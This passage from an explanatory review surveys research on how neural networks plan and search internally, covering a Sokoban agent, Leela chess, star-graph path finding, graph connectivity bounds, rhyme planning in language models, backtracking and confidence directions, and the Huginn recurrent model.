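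The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

- **Starting:** It raises the values in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
- **Extending:** Small sets of weights, applied in the same way at every square, lengthen the route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
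- **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the failed part and lets an alternative emerge.
- **Choosing:** Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the pruning as a form of backtracking, although the network can develop other routes at the same time.

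To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more than 37 path channels, the researchers also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

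The researchers tested how the network chose between routes on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes appeared in the activations with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### Is this search, and is the network an optimiser?

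In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no value attached to each plan, and the levels that benefited most from extra time were not those on which A* had to explore the most states. The path channels may explain why they found no such value. The network spreads its evaluation along the route, with positive values coming from targets and negative ones from obstacles, rather than giving a complete plan a single score.

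By the definitions used here, the network looks ahead and plans. It also performs a limited kind of search, because it generates competing routes, strengthens or weakens them according to where they lead, and keeps one. Its evaluation is crude, because the values do not reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually picks a short route only because that route connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They have shown the competition most clearly between routes for a single box, and it is less clear how the network compares complete solutions.

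Leela's network looks ahead on the selected puzzles and probably plans on some of them, since it uses future moves and their consequences to choose its current move. The evidence that it searches is much weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban network does.

The Sokoban researchers also claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that has itself learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Such a system's goal might differ from the one its training rewarded. Their 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, already described the network this way. The 2025 paper states that the network settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers exist, citing the network's planning process and path values that omit the penalty for each step.

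Whether these networks count as optimisers depends on the definition. In his post on Leela, Jenner notes that the original definition requires an explicit representation of the objective, and he doubts that Leela has one. The Sokoban network builds its plan around the targets on the board, but its preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow and is not represented as a goal. The network is therefore a good example of learned planning towards a goal, but a weaker example of an optimiser whose goal researchers could locate and replace.

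### Why the results do not transfer directly to language models

Both networks have a convenient place to store future moves, because their activations follow the board's layout. In Sokoban, a move affects only nearby squares, so the same few weights can extend a route anywhere on the board. A language model has no fixed place for an argument it has not yet written, and many continuations may be equally good, so researchers often don't know which future steps to look for.

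The architectures differ too. Leela's attention runs in both directions between squares, while a token in a standard language model can draw only on earlier tokens. The Sokoban network can rerun its layers on the same position, whereas a standard language model uses each layer once per token. This repetition may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a conventional network without these loops. But that agent also trained only on Sokoban, where careless moves are often irreversible. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may likewise favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

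The failures do not transfer directly to language models either, because Leela's policy network has to choose its move in a single pass, while a language model that misses something in one pass can still work it out in writing.

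## How far can language models plan without writing the steps down?

When a language model answers without writing out intermediate steps, it has to do any planning in its activations. Researchers call this latent planning. To measure its limits, they need a task that a model can solve only by looking ahead. Xu and colleagues used star graphs, a kind of path-finding puzzle on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had done no better than guessing.

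### How many steps fit into one pass?

In a star graph, several branches of equal length lead outwards from a starting point. This one has three branches of three points each:

```
       17 ---- 4 ---- 29
      /
    8 --- 23 ---- 11 ---- 6
      \
       5 ---- 30 ---- 14
```

The model receives a list of the links, the start (8) and a target at the end of one branch (6). It has to name the first point on the way to the target. The links near the start don't show which branch is right, because 17, 23 and 5 each have one link back to 8 and one link onwards. A guess among them is right one time in three. The link at the target shows only that 11 comes just before 6, so the model has to get from 6 to 11 and from 11 to 23 before it can answer "23". Xu and colleagues count this as a depth of three, the number of steps from start to target.

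The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth. A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to solve three steps but not four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, in this way, so they switched off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt. It reached seven steps with the examples and five without them. A model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient standard.

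Larger models handled many branches better than long ones. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches of three steps, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved them perfectly. But no model trained on graphs with branches of six steps learned to solve them, even with only two branches and 13 points.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps still beat chance on graphs that required up to eight. They could carry out the procedure at depths where models trained directly had failed to learn it. Learning it is hard because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued, training provides no signal for partial progress.

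Written steps remove this difficulty. When the training text spelled out the route back from the target, the models learned to solve graphs of 20 steps, the deepest Xu and colleagues tried, in only 20 training updates. The researchers also taught the small transformer with written steps and then gradually removed them. Afterward, it could solve six steps in its activations on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had learned on its own.

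The models appear to solve the task by working backwards from the target. On graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors named a later point on the correct branch, which suggests that it had stopped too early. Xu and colleagues call this strategy backtracking, but the model does not abandon a failed path. Only one link leads back from each point, so the model has no alternatives to compare, and the depths they report measure look-ahead rather than search.

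These limits matter for whether people can supervise models by reading their reasoning. If the same limits apply to other tasks, a model would have to write down any complicated plan. But a model might plan further ahead on many real problems, because they offer hints along the way and star graphs do not.

### Following every path at once

With different training data, small transformers can look much further ahead. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used graphs with one-way links and no loops. Randomly generated graphs rarely require the model to look more than a step or two ahead, so they built a training set with no useful shortcuts and problems spread evenly across the number of steps required. A six-layer model then solved almost every problem, up to the 20-step maximum that fit in its input. Xu and colleagues attribute this success to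 the mix of easy and hard problems. Each extra step repeats the same computation, so a model can learn the procedure on easy graphs and extend it to harder ones. However, a model trained on up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but no more.

To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues altered its attention weights one at a time and traced which changes affected the answer. They found that the model uses a method they call path merging. For each point in the graph, the model keeps a record of which other points can be reached from it. If the record for point 1 includes 3, and the record for 3 includes 5, the next layer adds 5 to the record for 1. The model does this for all points at once. Each layer can join two records that cover the same distance, so the distance covered can double with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

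This is search in the sense used here because the model covers every possible continuation, checks which ones contain the goal and chooses its first step accordingly. It is unusual because the model records which points it can reach instead of keeping separate routes, and it cannot concentrate on promising routes. It also relies on the prompt to list every state. In Countdown or chess, the model would have to generate the states itself, and it could not keep a record for each one.

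Even with the states supplied, fewer of Saparov and colleagues' training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models did not reliably need less training. Letting the model write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, in line with Ma and Sojoudi's proof, but learning still became harder on larger graphs. All these models were small, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

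### What the number of layers permits

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, calculated how far this kind of computation can reach. Their task is to decide which points in a graph are connected, with links that run both ways. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to

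3^L

where the diameter is the longest distance between two connected points, measured along the shortest route. To see where the 3 comes from, take a table A with a 1 wherever two points are linked or identical, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself r times gives Aʳ, which has a positive entry wherever two points are at most r steps apart. Each attention layer can multiply three copies of what it receives:

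Aʳ · Aʳ · Aʳ = A³ʳ

A model with L layers covers 3^L steps, so two layers cover 9 and eight cover 6,561. If the weights cannot be negative, this limit is exact, because for any choice of weights the model fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer that discovered a procedure for only three steps. The tasks and architectures differ, but the gap is so large that a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the failure.

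Experiments by Ye and colleagues also suggest that training matters. The researchers trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs, and the models did almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. But they nearly always failed on two separate chains of ten points, although each chain is only 9 steps long. The models had learned a shortcut of assuming that two points with many links are connected. Training on graphs too deep for the model encourages this shortcut. When the researchers removed such graphs from the training data, the models learned the correct procedure.

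### Planned words in ordinary text

Ordinary writing rarely requires a model to look many steps ahead, but rhyming requires some look-ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". They also activated features for an unrelated word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

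This evidence is causal because changing the activations changed the text. The presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" suggests the model held two candidates, but the researchers did not show that it evaluated the lines leading to each. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model's activations must represent a future word and cause the model to write it (forward planning), and the same representation must also shape the words that come before it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example meets only the first condition.

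The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features' activations by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

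Hanna and Ameisen say that models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have not yet written, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". They offer this as a reply to the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. By the definitions used here, both tests show look-ahead but not planning in the full sense, because a model could pass them without evaluating the consequences of a sequence of actions.

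*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example from code. A model was writing a function to form the largest number from a set of digits, and a feature for "sort" was active before the model reached that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a solution that did not sort the digits. This evidence is also causal, though it comes from a single example.

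### Does a rhyme need a plan?

Researchers disagree about how commonly language models plan their rhymes. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference to a model's activations at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that even the smallest models plan their rhymes.

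In a further test for planning, the model had to supply the deleted last word of each second line without seeing the first line. It returned to the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, but this could happen without planning. A model that took the rhyme into account only at the last word would still choose a rhyming word that suited the line, and the line would then help it find that word again.

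Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison. They changed the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models and checked whether the new second line made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did. It did not, although the changes often altered the rhyme. They conclude that these models identify the rhyme early but seldom choose the preceding words to lead up to it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show why it matters which token's activations researchers change. They trained probes on activations at the line break and found information about the coming rhyme, especially in larger models. They then used activation patching to replace activations in one couplet with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at one token.

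| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break, and five attention heads carried most of that information to the line break. The other models apparently drew on the rhyme word directly as they generated the next line. Patching that word may change only the sound they have to match, so its effect may not show that they chose a word in advance. The same doubt applies to some of Maar and colleagues' interventions, which also targeted the last word. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching, but the difference between the models is very large.

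### Does the model keep alternatives?

A model that searches needs more than one candidate. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models to find paths in graphs that each contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy. After a model had chosen one correct path, they asked how much its activations before the answer revealed about the other. They compressed the activations and the paths into simple codes and measured the mutual information between them:

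I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other.

On paths of four points, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On paths of six points, the ratio fell to 1.45. The models retain some information about alternatives, but less on harder problems. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the model would switch paths, so this evidence is only statistical. Path merging could also produce this information without the model comparing complete routes.

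### What happens before a model writes "wait"

Models trained to reason in text often stop and reconsider, and researchers have looked for the activations that trigger this. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and calculated a direction, a pattern of changes across the activations:

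v = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

The direction worked best when it was taken from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Adding it to the reasoning model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. This worked even when the direction was calculated from the original Llama model, but adding it to the original model had no such effect. Reasoning training apparently taught the model to respond to information that the original model already contained.

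The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was often present when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes absent when it did. Ward and colleagues also measured its effect by counting words such as "wait", which alone are weak evidence of backtracking.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined what models do after proposing an answer. Three models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, but in about 87% of their reasoning texts, it was the same answer every time. The models were therefore mostly checking an answer rather than choosing between different ones, although a model may try several methods that lead to the same result.

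After each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and used the ratings to find a direction that separated high confidence from low. When they added this direction starting at a proposal partway through the reasoning, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and made about four fewer proposals. When they subtracted it, the models wrote about 2,500 more tokens and made nearly five more proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case. But when they added the direction from the beginning, one model's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it had become too confident to correct early mistakes.

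In a search, an evaluation can determine when to stop, and confidence seems able to play this role. But Cheng and colleagues caution that steering a model with a direction does not prove that the model normally uses the direction that way. Without steering, only two of the three models showed a relationship between the direction's strength and whether the model settled on its answer.

### Changing an answer without writing

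Some models can revise their answers without producing any text. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers, much as the Sokoban network reruns its layers. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so researchers can see what answer it would give after each one. Cui and Ye (2026) recorded these answers for 260 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*.

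When the model was asked how biologists classify starfish, its leading answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm". Such reversals occurred in 32% of cases, counting only reversals in which each answer had led for at least three repetitions. In 72% of the reversals, the model switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It also took longer to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

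Cui and Ye describe this as search and report that the model was more accurate when it changed its answer. But only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct option, and they did not test whether preventing reversals would lower accuracy. The higher accuracy may instead come from differences between the questions that led to reversals and the others.

A changed answer is search only if the model changes it after exploring and comparing alternatives. Huginn assigns probabilities to four candidate answers, but the question supplies those answers, and Cui and Ye did not look for separate lines of reasoning behind them. The model might associate starfish with fish quickly and recall "echinoderm" more slowly, so that the second answer becomes more probable than the first without any exploration.
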